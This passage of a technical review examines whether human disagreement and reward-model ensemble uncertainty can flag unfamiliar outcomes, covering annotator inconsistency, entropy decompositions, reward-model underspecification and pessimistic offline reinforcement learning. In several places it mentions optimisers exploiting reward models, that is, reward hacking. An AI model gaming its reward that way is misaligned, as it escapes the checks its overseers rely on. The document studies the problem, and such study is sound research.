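The 57 per cent share of non-attitudes cannot be generalised to all annotations, because all 44 cases were sampled for their conflicting ratings. The coders used the non-attitude label mainly where they could think of no preference that anyone might have about the content. They applied it to all 18 greetings and similar exchanges, seven of the eight factual exchanges and none of the four value-laden ones. Three of the value-laden exchanges were coded as constructed preferences, and the fourth was the one about insurrections. On moral questions, PRISM therefore provides no examples of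 non-attitudes and only a few of constructed preferences.

The second test used the PluriHarms ratings, which run from 0 to 100, to check whether people respond to a prompt's meaning or its wording. It covered seven pairs of similar prompts and 100 annotators. Ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons (36 per cent), but four of the seven pairs differed in meaning, so some of those gaps were reasonable. The three pairs with equivalent meanings are the better test, and their ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of comparisons. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

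Annotators who were more consistent than the median rated prompts an average of 13.19 points more harmful than less consistent annotators did. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's harm classification for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The paper's abstract describes the 13 points as the shift in mean ratings caused by this filtering, but the analysis reports it as the gap between the two groups. If the groups are equally large, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall mean by only half the gap, about 6.6 points.

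Part of the gap may come from the scale. Someone who rates nearly everything above 90 will rarely differ from themselves by 15 points, so they will usually count as consistent however carefully they think. Ghafouri and colleagues don't claim that the filtered verdicts are correct, and they leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models. But their result shows that a majority verdict on harm can depend on whether unstable answers are included.

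### Borderline cases and disagreement without fault

A person can answer a question consistently even when it has no right answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives a man 1.8 metres tall as a borderline case of "tall". Someone who calls him tall ten times out of ten is consistent, but has not discovered a fact about whether he is tall.

Morality seems to have borderline cases too. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, considers a person who can save either a friend or a group of strangers. Saving the friend is permissible if a few strangers die as a result, but not if very many do, and no exact number seems to mark the limit. Gamester, in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, argues that philosophers who think moral claims express attitudes rather than state moral facts can also make sense of borderline cases.

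Disagreement should work well as a measure here. Nearly everyone will agree about two strangers and about a million, and verdicts will probably divide somewhere in between, where the concept of permissibility doesn't settle the answer. But the same pattern would appear if there were an exact limit and nobody knew where it was, the kind of view that *Epistemicism and Moral Vagueness* defends. A survey therefore cannot distinguish vagueness from ignorance. The difference matters because an AI's guess about a disputed case can be wrong, and lead it to do something impermissible, only if there is an exact limit.

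Philosophers also discuss faultless disagreement, in which one person accepts a claim, another rejects it and neither has made a mistake. Taste is the standard example. Wright (2021) writes in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement* that most theorists now reject the idea as incoherent, and that the simplest argument against it goes as follows. Suppose Ann accepts a claim, Ben denies it and neither is mistaken. If the claim were true, Ben would be mistaken, so it is not true. But then Ann is mistaken to accept it, which contradicts the assumption.

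Relativists avoid the argument by holding that such a claim is true or false only relative to a person's perspective. Kolbel defends a version of this view in *Faultless Disagreement*. If he is right, Ann and Ben can disagree forever even though both have settled values. Whether their disagreement matters then depends on what the AI has to do. It can give Ann the 356-word answer about necklaces and Ben the 53-word one, but the village clinic must either close or stay open. Two settled sets of values may therefore fail to determine a shared decision.

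### Old disputes

A measure of disagreement will most strongly flag some of the most familiar questions. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49 per cent favoured keeping privileges for the Bumiputera (Malays and other indigenous groups) and 48 per cent favoured equal treatment regardless of race and religion. Answers differed by group, with 73 per cent of Malay respondents supporting the privileges and 65 per cent of respondents from East Malaysia supporting equal treatment. One can therefore predict fairly well who will object to either policy, but not who will object to an outcome that nobody has considered before.

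Treating an old dispute as an unexplored question leads to the wrong response. Asking more people will only confirm the split, and people already have ways of living with it, such as elections, courts and leaving the choice to individuals. A penalty for disagreement doesn't help an AI choose between the two policies either. About half of the respondents would reject each one, so the penalty would be nearly the same for both. It would favour a third option that people argue about less, but they may argue about it less only because few have noticed it.

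The warning is still partly true, because the AI lacks a verdict that both sides accept. Some people in old disputes are also unsure of their own views. *The Interactive Effects of Ambivalence and Certainty on Political Opinion Stability*, a study of registered voters in Florida, found that people's ambivalence and certainty jointly predicted whether their attitudes to abortion remained stable. To tell an old dispute from an unfamiliar case, an AI would need a history of people's answers and reasons as well as the size of the split.

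### Who sits on the panel

The amount of disagreement also depends on who gives the verdicts. In the Malaysian survey, two respondents picked from the whole sample would disagree about half the time, but two Malay respondents would disagree only about 39 per cent of the time, assuming that everyone who didn't support the privileges opposed them. A small panel can also miss minority views. If one person in ten objects to an outcome, four randomly chosen evaluators will include no objector 66 per cent of the time. This happens in practice. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) collected new labels for sentence pairs on which the original annotators had been unanimous, and found systematic variation for some of those pairs.

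Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, compare building a preference dataset to running a survey. They recommend defining the population first, recruiting by quotas, and then weighting the answers to correct imbalances. They report that since 2022 the developers of major models have almost stopped disclosing who their annotators are. Without that information, outsiders cannot tell whether low disagreement reflects wide agreement or a narrow panel.

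A panel that matches the population in age, sex and ethnicity could still miss a point of view. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* cites a dataset, DICES, in which demographic factors predicted disagreement about safety. But *Who and What?* (2026) found that label variation may depend more on how individuals respond to particular items than on the annotators' recorded characteristics, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent annotators were. Survey methods can help represent a population once someone has chosen it, but whether the clinic's panel should consist of villagers, taxpayers or doctors is itself a question about values.

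### Judging an outcome from its description

Evaluators who have lived through something often judge it differently from those who haven't. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) describes earlier research in which annotators with lived experience of a text's topic saw the text differently from graduate students without that experience. A panel judging a plan to close a village clinic can include people who have lost one. But nobody has lived through an outcome without precedent, such as a society that includes software copies of people, so everyone on a panel judging it would lack relevant experience, as the graduate students did.

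Most of the evidence on human disagreement is similarly limited. The kidney studies asked laypeople about invented patients, and Keswani and colleagues warn that medical professionals might decide differently. *PluriHarms* had English-speaking annotators in the United States rate prompts without seeing how an AI would respond. The reactor example suggests that much can depend on a few words, even when the danger is real and well understood.

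An AI could test for this by describing the same outcome in several ways and counting how often each evaluator's verdict changes. Frequent changes would suggest that people are reacting to the wording and that their preferences are constructed, even if the whole panel changes its verdict together. The test cannot show what evaluators would think after living with the result for ten years, and evaluators who all imagine those years in the same mistaken way will agree under every description.

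## What disagreement among trained models shows

An optimiser may compare thousands of options, far more than a panel of people could judge, so the evaluators are usually models trained on people's judgments. Disagreement is then measured by the spread of the ensemble's predictions. People on a panel differ in their interests, beliefs and experience, whereas the models in an ensemble usually learn from the same comparisons. Training pushes each model towards the same prediction of how likely an annotator is to prefer one response to another. The models differ where the comparisons do not determine that prediction.

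A panel and an ensemble can therefore give opposite signals. Suppose thousands of annotators have compared short answers with long ones, and half prefer each. A panel will split over the next such pair, but the ensemble will be unanimous because every model will have learned to predict a 50 per cent chance that an annotator prefers the short answer. Suppose instead that a prompt is in a language that hardly appears in the training data. Speakers of that language may all prefer the same response while the models' predictions vary widely.

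### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Uncertainty is epistemic if more data would reduce it. It is aleatoric if it comes from variation in the labels or outcomes themselves, which more data of the same kind would not reduce. The models' uncertainty about the rare language is epistemic, and their uncertainty about the length of an answer is aleatoric.

Whether uncertainty is aleatoric depends on the model's input. A reward model's input usually includes the prompt and the responses but not the evaluator's identity, so the model predicts 50 per cent both when evaluators split into two equal camps with firm views and when they choose by tossing coins. If the input also identified the evaluator, the model could predict the camps' choices almost perfectly, but not the coin tosses. A reward model's aleatoric uncertainty therefore mixes opposed values with careless errors and unformed views.

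Entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, allows one to calculate the two kinds separately. If a model predicts that an annotator will prefer a response with probability p, the entropy of its prediction is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

This is 1 bit when p is 0.5, 0.47 bits when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and 0 when the model is certain. For an ensemble of M models whose predictions p₁, …, p_M have the average p̄, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) gives the standard decomposition:

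H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(p_m) + I.

The total uncertainty, H(p̄), is the entropy of the models' average prediction. The aleatoric part is the average of the models' own entropies. The epistemic part is the remainder, I, called mutual information, which is how much one would expect to learn about the annotator's choice by finding out which model is right. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) explains that this part is large when the models disagree and is zero when they agree.

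| Predictions in the ensemble | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy of the models | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model predicts 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Half predict 0.9 and half 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Every model predicts 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0 |

If people are evenly split and every model has learned this, the total entropy is 1 bit and none of it comes from disagreement between models. If half the models predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the average prediction is still 0.5 and the total is still 1 bit. But each model's entropy is only 0.47 bits, so disagreement accounts for the other 0.53. *RewardUQ* (2026) decomposes the variance of the label for preference comparisons. The total variance is 0.25 in both examples above, but disagreement between models contributes nothing in the first and 0.16 in the second.

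The models in an ensemble can therefore agree where people are divided, and more data makes this more likely. Suppose people are evenly split and each model estimates the split from its own sample of 16 labels. The predictions will have a standard deviation of 0.125, and the mutual information will be about 0.05 bits. With 100 labels each, the mutual information falls to about 0.007 bits, although people are as divided as before. Models with plenty of data converge on a prediction of 50 per cent, but measuring familiarity by disagreement depends on evaluators diverging where people's values don't settle the question. An AI that looks only at the spread between models will mistake this for a familiar, settled case.

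Using the models' average entropy as well would solve the problem if their predictions reflected how people divide, but often they don't, because developers train on the majority vote. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer the shorter answer in every pair. The majority vote among five annotators will favour the shorter answer in 68 per cent of pairs, and among 51 annotators in 93 per cent. Models trained on majority votes learn these inflated figures, and in the extreme they all predict about 0.97, as in the last row of the table. Both parts of the uncertainty are then low, although 40 per cent of people disagree with the majority.

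The estimate of the aleatoric part is also unreliable far from the training data. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) defines this part as the uncertainty that would remain if the model's true parameters were known. The average over an ensemble estimates it well only if some of the models are close to the truth. For an outcome unlike any that people have judged, each model's estimate of how much their judgments would vary is itself a guess.

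*RewardUQ* explains that reward models using the Bradley-Terry formula assume each response has one fixed score and treat all variation in annotators' choices as noise in the act of choosing. Any uncertainty about the score itself is then epistemic, so a spread of scores shows only how poorly the data determine the score. It cannot represent two groups of people who would give the same response different scores.

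### Twenty-five reward models

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) show how epistemic disagreement grows when models score new outputs. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes. The copies of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models for each size and task. The tasks were judging summaries of Reddit posts, judging the helpfulness of an assistant's replies, and checking whether summaries were faithful to their source.

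The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out examples of the familiar kind, so a developer would have had no reason to choose one over another based on these results. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, they predicted the preferred summary 71.4 per cent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. For helpfulness, the figures were 69.2 per cent and 0.6 points.

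The reward models disagreed when selecting outputs. The researchers used one model to pick the best of several responses, then scored its choice with the others. Models from a different pretraining run scored the choice much lower than the selecting model did, and lower than models from the same run did. The gap persisted in larger models. Given 16 responses, two models from different pretraining runs picked different ones as best more than half the time, for both Reddit summaries and helpfulness.

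Comparing whole rankings is more informative than comparing top choices, because a different top choice may mean little if several of the 16 responses are nearly equal. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against one reward model, sampled five responses to each prompt at intervals during training, and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. Training the policy reduced agreement between the rankings, particularly when the KL penalty was weak, and agreement was lower for reward models from different pretraining runs.

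Machine learning researchers call it underspecification when a training process produces models that are reliably good on familiar data but vary on unfamiliar data. Here, the comparisons did not determine how to score the new responses, so chance differences in pretraining did. The ensemble's disagreement grew as optimisation moved the outputs away from the training data, which supports using an ensemble to detect unfamiliar cases. But the size of the disagreement also depended on how the researchers built the ensemble. Models from the same pretraining run agreed more with one another, even though they were trained on no better evidence about what people wanted.

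The experiment also does not show that people would have disagreed about the contested responses. Annotators might have immediately agreed that a summary was bad, in which case the value was settled and a few more comparisons would have made the models agree.

### Scores that differ without disagreement

Some of the spread in an ensemble is not uncertainty at all. Adding a constant to every Bradley-Terry score changes no prediction, and because annotators compare only responses to the same prompt, the constant can even differ from one prompt to the next:

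r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x).

Suppose one reward model scores two responses 3 and 1, and another scores them 13 and 11. The difference is 2 in both models, so both predict that 88 per cent of annotators will prefer the first response. The models match on everything they could have learned from the comparisons. Yet their scores for each response are 10 points apart, and an AI that treated this spread as a warning would avoid both responses.

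*RewardUQ* converts an ensemble's scores into a range for the probability that one response is preferred to another. The upper end compares the first response's highest plausible score with the second's lowest, and the lower end does the reverse. For the uncorrected scores above, allowing one standard deviation either way, the range would run from almost 0 to almost 1.

Arbitrary constants can also hide disagreement. Suppose two models both give a response 2 points, but one gives the alternative 0 and the other gives it 4. The spread for the first response is zero, although the models disagree about which response is better.

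Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, point out that even infinite data would not determine the per-prompt constants. Spurious disagreement therefore differs from epistemic uncertainty, which more comparisons would reduce. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same preferences disagreed about identical responses, and the paper concludes that this reflected meaningful differences in the preferences they had learned. That conclusion requires the ten models to share a common zero for each prompt, because otherwise some of the disagreement could be spurious.

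Shifting all of a model's scores by one constant, as Gao and colleagues did, leaves the differences between prompts in place. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small training penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair. This pushes both (3, 1) and (13, 11) towards (1, −1), so the false disagreement disappears. *RewardUQ* uses the same penalty and notes that practitioners often overlook the problem. Xu and colleagues avoid it by training a model that takes both responses together and predicts only the difference between their scores. One can also measure the spread of the predicted probabilities, as the entropy decomposition does. All of these corrected measures are still relative, so they can show that models agree about which of two plans is better, but not that either plan is acceptable.

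### Does model uncertainty track human disagreement?

Model uncertainty could still stand in for human disagreement if both were high in the same cases. In the most direct test, *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, Singh and Pakrashi (2026) fine-tuned eight image classifiers from three families and compared them with people on two datasets. In CIFAR-10H, 51 people labelled each of 10,000 small photos of animals and vehicles. In FER+, up to ten people chose an emotion for each of 3,572 faces.

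| | Photos | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Models unanimous, where people were unanimous | 93% | 81% |
| Models unanimous, where people were divided | 78% | 46% |
| Share of all images on which models were unanimous and people divided | 50.4% | 33.5% |

The result for photos is less alarming than it looks. With 51 people, one stray click is enough to make a photo count as divided, and most of the divided photos had little disagreement. A majority of the models chose the wrong label for only 8 of the 5,044 photos in the bottom row. Many of these divisions probably resemble the careless errors that make human panels look more divided than they are.

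Faces are closer to contested values, because people can look carefully and still differ over whether someone is sad or just has a neutral expression. For faces, the rank correlation between human disagreement and disagreement among the models' chosen labels was 0.42, where 1 means that both rank the images in the same order. The correlation with the models' average entropy was higher, at 0.57. For photos, the two correlations were 0.32 and 0.36. This fits the decomposition, in which disagreement among people should appear as uncertainty within each model rather than as differences between models. Singh and Pakrashi attribute the weak match to training, since the models learned from a single label or a majority vote for each image and had no information about how people divided.

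A model's predictions can correlate highly with the actual figures and still be far off. If 90, 70 and 50 per cent of people approve of three outcomes and a model predicts 99, 95 and 90 per cent, it ranks the outcomes correctly from least to most divisive but badly underestimates the disagreement over each. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) therefore recommends measuring both the correlation and the gap between the predicted and actual shares.

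In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected an unusually large number of judgments per item on chatbot responses. For 50 open-ended prompts, 25 people rated each of 750 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of 500 pairs, for a total of 31,250 judgments. They then compared people's average ratings with scores from 56 language models, six reward models and four AI judges. Scores from all three types of model correlated substantially less with people's ratings where people disagreed most.

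This finding shows less than it may seem to. If 25 people spread their ratings evenly over a five-point scale, the average is 3. The most divisive responses therefore tend to have similar averages, and even an excellent predictor would struggle to rank them. The experiment also tested only the models' scores, not their uncertainty, so it doesn't show whether the models were less confident, or disagreed more with one another, about the divisive responses. It does support a narrower criticism by Jiang and colleagues, that reward models assign quite different scores to responses that people on average consider equally good. Optimising for these scores will favour some of those responses over others.

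Combining models from several companies may not reproduce human variety either. Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each write 50 metaphors about time, and the 1,250 responses formed two main clusters, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". Writing is a different task from judging, so this is only indirect evidence about evaluators.

Epistemic uncertainty is better at predicting a reward model's own mistakes. Xu and colleagues estimated it with a single model that accounts for distance from the training data. On two standard benchmarks, the model's choices became less accurate as its uncertainty rose. They send the most uncertain comparisons to a stronger AI judge, but ignore aleatoric uncertainty when choosing which to send, because a stronger judge may not help much when people themselves vary. On the hard part of one benchmark, a leading reward model chose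 correctly only 46.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 78.9 per cent. A better evaluator could answer most of those comparisons correctly, so the reward model's difficulty with them was not evidence of unsettled values.

### Reward models that predict how people divide

A distributional reward model predicts a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. The simplest kind predicts an average and a variance, which describe a bell curve. The curve can mislead when annotators split into opposing groups. If half rate a response 0 and half rate it 4, the curve peaks at 2, a rating nobody gave.

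In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a model that can predict a score distribution with several peaks. A language model first converts the prompt and response into a list of numbers. Guided by those numbers, a small network then starts from random noise and removes it step by step until it produces a set of scores. Repeating this 32 times from different noise gives 32 samples, which may form one cluster or several.

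The researchers compared the samples with repeated human ratings of the same responses, on a scale from 0 to 4. The model's samples formed separate clusters for 37.6 per cent of responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5 per cent of those whose ratings differed by two points or more, and 63.2 per cent of those that received both low and high scores. The pattern for correctness was almost the same.

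So the model does respond to human disagreement, but it is a weak warning signal. Raters disagreed widely, with helpfulness ratings at least two points apart, on about 43 per cent of the responses. Combined with the rates above, this means they disagreed widely on about 53 per cent of the responses with separate clusters and 35 per cent of the others. Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, since each response had only a few raters and a small panel can miss a division in the population.

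The predicted distributions were also closer to people's ratings than a baseline that predicts the same overall mix of ratings for every response, so the model had learned something about which responses divide people. For helpfulness, the predicted ratings would have to move by an average of 0.80 points to match the human ones, compared with 1.03 for the baseline. For correctness, the model did better on this measure (0.85 against 1.02) but slightly worse than the baseline on two others.

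This model learned from numerical ratings, but most preference data consist of comparisons, which contain less information about disagreement. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley-Terry formula can represent a split vote only by moving two scores closer together. A 60 to 40 vote gives a score difference of 0.41, whether everyone finds the responses nearly equal or two camps feel strongly in opposite directions. In their experiments, models trained on the actual vote shares gave smaller differences than models trained on majority votes.

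Adding a variance for each response does not solve this by itself. If r is a response's average score and s is the standard deviation of its scores, the predicted probability that an annotator prefers response 1 is

P = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Average scores of 2 and 0 with standard deviations of 1 give a probability of 92 per cent. Averages of 4 and 0 with standard deviations of 2 give exactly the same probability. Comparisons alone cannot determine the scale of the variance, so a large value might mean deep disagreement or just a stretched scale.

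Fang and colleagues prove that two further labels for each response are enough to determine both its average and its standard deviation. One label records whether the response passes a low threshold of quality, and the other records whether it passes a high one. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. A response with an 84 per cent chance of passing the low threshold and a 50 per cent chance of passing the high one must have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If another response has a 69 per cent chance of passing the low threshold and the same chance of passing the high one, its average is also 1 but its standard deviation is 2, so people differ twice as much about it.

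In practice, however, the threshold labels came from an existing reward model or an AI judge rather than from many people. With these labels, a reward model trained on one set of human preferences chose the better response in a standard benchmark 82.1 per cent of the time, up from 71.7 per cent for an ordinary reward model. Some of that gain may come from extra information in the labels supplied by the existing model or judge. The higher accuracy also doesn't show that the learned variance matches human disagreement. Testing that would require a comparison with repeated human votes, like the one Wang and colleagues made.

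*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) separates the two sources of disagreement by measuring both the spread of an ensemble and the spread of several annotators' ratings. This is probably the soundest approach for responses that people can inspect, because neither measure has to stand in for the other. But an optimiser evaluates many outcomes that nobody has rated, so a model would also have to predict the annotators' spread. An ensemble of distributional models could show how certain that prediction is. If every model predicts an even split, people are probably divided. If some models predict an even split and others predict near-unanimity, it is still unclear whether people would be divided, and asking them could settle it.

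## Uncertainty penalties in offline reinforcement learning

A measure of uncertainty can help prevent harm only if it changes what an optimiser does. The simplest way to use one is to subtract an uncertainty penalty, which grows with the uncertainty, from the estimated reward. Much of the theory of such penalties comes from offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from a fixed set of records, with no new trials. Each record lists a state, the action someone took, the reward and the next state. For example, a hospital may have years of records of patients' conditions, the doses doctors gave and what happened afterwards, but cannot let a program experiment with doses.

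### Why unrecorded actions look too good

Suppose a hospital has tried one treatment on 100 patients and nine others on one patient each. The first has an average benefit of 0.5, the other nine have no average benefit, and individual results have a standard deviation of 1. The estimate for the first treatment will probably be within 0.2 of the truth. Each of the other estimates depends on a single patient, so there is a 96 per cent chance that at least one of the nine useless treatments will look better than the first.

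Each estimate here is unbiased. The error comes from choosing the highest one, because estimates based on little data vary most and so are most likely to be highest by chance. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, call this a spurious correlation between the choice and the errors in the estimates, since both depend on the same data.

The problem grows over a sequence of actions. The value of an action includes the value of what the agent can do next, and standard methods calculate this from the estimate for the best next action. If that estimate is too high, so are the estimates for the actions leading up to it. Upadhyay (2026) points out in *UNIQ* that an agent in ordinary reinforcement learning can correct such errors with new experience. It takes the overrated action, gets a poor reward and lowers its estimate. An offline learner can't try the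 action, so it never gets the reward that would correct the error.

Some methods use the records to train a model that predicts the next state, then train the policy on runs generated by that model. The policy then learns actions that the model wrongly predicts will succeed. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) used this approach without any safeguard to train simulated robots to walk. Several of the robots improved at first, but their real performance got worse after a few hundred rounds of training, much as Gao and colleagues' gold scores rose and then fell.

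### Deriving the penalty

In *MOPO*, Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020) derived a penalty for imagined runs. A policy's return is the sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a little below 1. Let η(π) be the return of policy π in the real world and η̂(π) its return in the learned model. Suppose the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in state s is known, so the model can be wrong only about the next state.

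Let V(s′) be the real return from state s′ onwards, and let G(s, a) be the average of V over the next states that the model predicts, minus its average over the next states that really occur. Then

η̂(π) − η(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ × γG(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where E is the average over runs in the model. To see why, imagine following the model for one step and the real world after that, then the model for two steps, and so on. Each extra step in the model changes the expected return by exactly that step's term in the sum.

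The learner cannot calculate G, because it doesn't know V. But suppose it has a quantity u(s, a) that bounds the model's error, so that G is never larger in size than c × u for some constant c. Setting λ = γc gives

η(π) ≥ E[ Σ γᵗ (r(sₜ, aₜ) − λu(sₜ, aₜ)) ].

The penalised return on the right is therefore a lower bound on the real return. All its terms are known, so the learner can maximise it inside the model.

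If no reward exceeds r_max in absolute value, one can set c = r_max / (1 − γ) and let u be a bound on the total difference between the predicted and real probabilities of the next states. This choice is safe, but it penalises heavily. With γ = 0.9 and r_max = 1, λ is 9. If the model gives two possible next states probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, and the real probabilities are 70 and 30, the total difference is 0.2 and the penalty is at least 1.8, which is more than any single reward.

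Yu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the policy π̂ that maximises the penalised return:

η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λε(π) for every policy π,

where ε(π) is the total discounted uncertainty along π's imagined runs. Suppose one policy has a real return of 80 and a λε of 5, and another has a return of 100 and a λε of 20. The first guarantees that π̂ earns at least 70, and the second only that it earns at least 60. The policy that produced the records should have a small ε, because the model learned from its behaviour, so π̂ should not do much worse than that policy.

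### MOPO and MOReL in practice

MOPO, Yu and colleagues' method, trains an ensemble of neural networks on the records. Each network predicts the next state and the reward as a bell curve. The policy takes a few simulated steps from recorded states, and MOPO subtracts λu from each predicted reward, where u is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. It then trains the policy on a mixture of real and simulated steps. MOPO uses u in place of the model's true error, which is unknown. Yu and colleagues say that this choice has no theoretical guarantee, and they leave λ for the user to set.

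MOPO trains an ensemble, but its u is based on the standard deviations the networks predict, not on how much the networks disagree. Suppose three networks predict that a robot will end up 1, 5 and 9 metres away, each with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres. They disagree by up to 8 metres, but u is only 0.1. If all three instead predict 5 metres with a standard deviation of 4, they agree completely and u is 4. MOPO's penalty therefore includes aleatoric uncertainty, and it can miss epistemic uncertainty when each network predicts a small standard deviation.

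MOReL, a method by Kidambi and colleagues, uses disagreement between models to identify unknown actions. It trains four models with different starting weights and finds the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If this distance exceeds a threshold, MOReL treats the action as unknown and moves the simulated agent permanently to an extra state called HALT, where it receives a penalty of κ at every step. With κ = 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the discounted penalties total 100, so the policy learns to avoid actions that lead to HALT.

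Kidambi and colleagues prove that the return in this pessimistic model can exceed the real return only by a small amount, which depends on the model's error in the known region. The modeled return can fall well below the real return if the policy soon reaches the unknown region. They also show that, in the worst case, no method that learns only from the records can do much better when the best policy visits states the records don't cover. Performance therefore depends on the quality of the records. MOReL's simulated ant scored 3,663 with records from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with records from random movements.

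MOReL's halt is cruder than MOPO's gradual penalty. Yu and colleagues note that MOPO lets a policy take a few risky steps and then return to familiar ground, which MOReL forbids. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a milder halt, in which an imagined run that enters an unfamiliar region ends with no further reward instead of a large loss. On twelve standard datasets, MOReL averaged 64.4 and MOPO 36.6, on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. The two methods also train their policies differently, so this comparison doesn't show that disagreement is the better penalty.

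### Staying close to recorded actions

Another family of methods penalises the policy for choosing actions that differ from the recorded ones, whereas MOPO and MOReL measure how well the models can predict an action's result. Some methods in this family use the KL divergence, as developers do to keep a language model close to its reference policy.

| Method | Penalises a new action with a predictable result? | Penalises a recorded action with a random result? |
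|---|---|---|
| Staying close to recorded actions | Yes | No |
| MOPO | Hardly | Yes |
| MOReL | No | No |

The table assumes that the models have learned correctly which results are predictable. When they have, a learner can do better than the runs in its records. Yu and colleagues took records of a simulated cheetah learning to run and changed the reward so that it had to jump as well. The best recorded run scored 1,809 under the new reward. MOPO scored 4,017, while the best method that stayed close to recorded actions scored 1,070. In a second task, a simulated ant that had learned to run straight ahead had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MOPO scored 2,531, slightly more than the best recorded run, while the same kind of learner without a penalty scored 14.

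Staying close to the recorded data works better when the records are narrow. On records from a single mediocre walking policy, one method that does this scored 81 and MOPO scored 18. MOPO can even do worse than simply copying the recorded actions. For a hopping robot whose records included expert runs, copying scored 112 and MOPO scored 24. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also reports that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance even when the records contain it.

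### The general theory of pessimism

Jin and colleagues extended the argument beyond learned models of the world. Suppose Γ(a) is large enough that the estimated value of every action a is within Γ(a) of its true value. A pessimistic learner chooses the action with the highest estimate minus Γ. If it chooses b when the best action is a*, then

true value of b ≥ estimate for b − Γ(b) ≥ estimate for a* − Γ(a*) ≥ true value of a* − 2Γ(a*).

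The first and last steps hold because Γ bounds the errors, and the middle step holds because the learner preferred b. The loss is therefore at most 2Γ(a*), however little the learner knows about the bad actions. For sequential decisions, Jin and colleagues prove that the loss is at most twice the total uncertainty along the best policy's path.

In the hospital example, subtracting 2/√n from each estimate, where n is the number of patients, lowers the well-tested treatment's estimate by 0.2 and each of the others by 2. The chance of choosing a useless treatment falls from 96 per cent to less than 10 per cent.

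When values depend linearly on a list of known features, Jin and colleagues use a kind of feature distance as the penalty, which is large for combinations of features that rarely occur in the records. In Bayesian linear regression, the same formula gives the standard deviation of the predictions made by all plausible models, so distance and disagreement coincide. They can differ in neural networks, where the members of an ensemble may agree even far from their training data.

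The theory does not show that pessimism is always best. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) compared three kinds of rule for making a single choice between several options: pessimistic rules, which subtract an uncertainty term, optimistic rules, which add one, and neutral rules, which do neither. All three have nearly the same worst-case loss. Any rule that does as well as possible in one situation does far worse than necessary in another.

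Pessimism does well when the records cover at least one good option, while optimism does well when they cover all the bad ones, because the untried options must then be good. The first condition is easier to meet. If the records thoroughly cover five out of ten options, chosen at random, Xiao and colleagues' result implies that pessimism has a better guarantee than optimism for at least 99.6 per cent of the possible choices of five.

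People rarely choose what to try at random. Medical records, for example, mostly contain treatments that doctors expected to work, which further favours pessimism. But if an AI can do things nobody could do before, its best options may all lie outside the records. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that when the data don't cover a target policy at all, reliable improvement is impossible without further assumptions.

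### The cost of never trying the unfamiliar

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) argue against pessimism using a slot machine with two arms. The first arm pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. All the records come from this arm, so nobody knows what the second one pays. The models in an ensemble trained on these records made similar predictions for the first arm, but the ensemble's uncertainty was about ten times as large for the second.

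Suppose the uncertainty is 0.03 for the seen arm and 0.3 for the unseen one, and that λ = 2. The seen arm's penalised score is 0.5 − 0.06 = 0.44. If the ensemble's average prediction for the unseen arm is m, its score is m − 0.6, so the learner will choose it only if m is above 1.04. But the arm's reward cannot exceed 1. For any λ above about 1.85, the learner stays with the seen arm whatever the ensemble predicts and whatever the unseen arm's true reward is.

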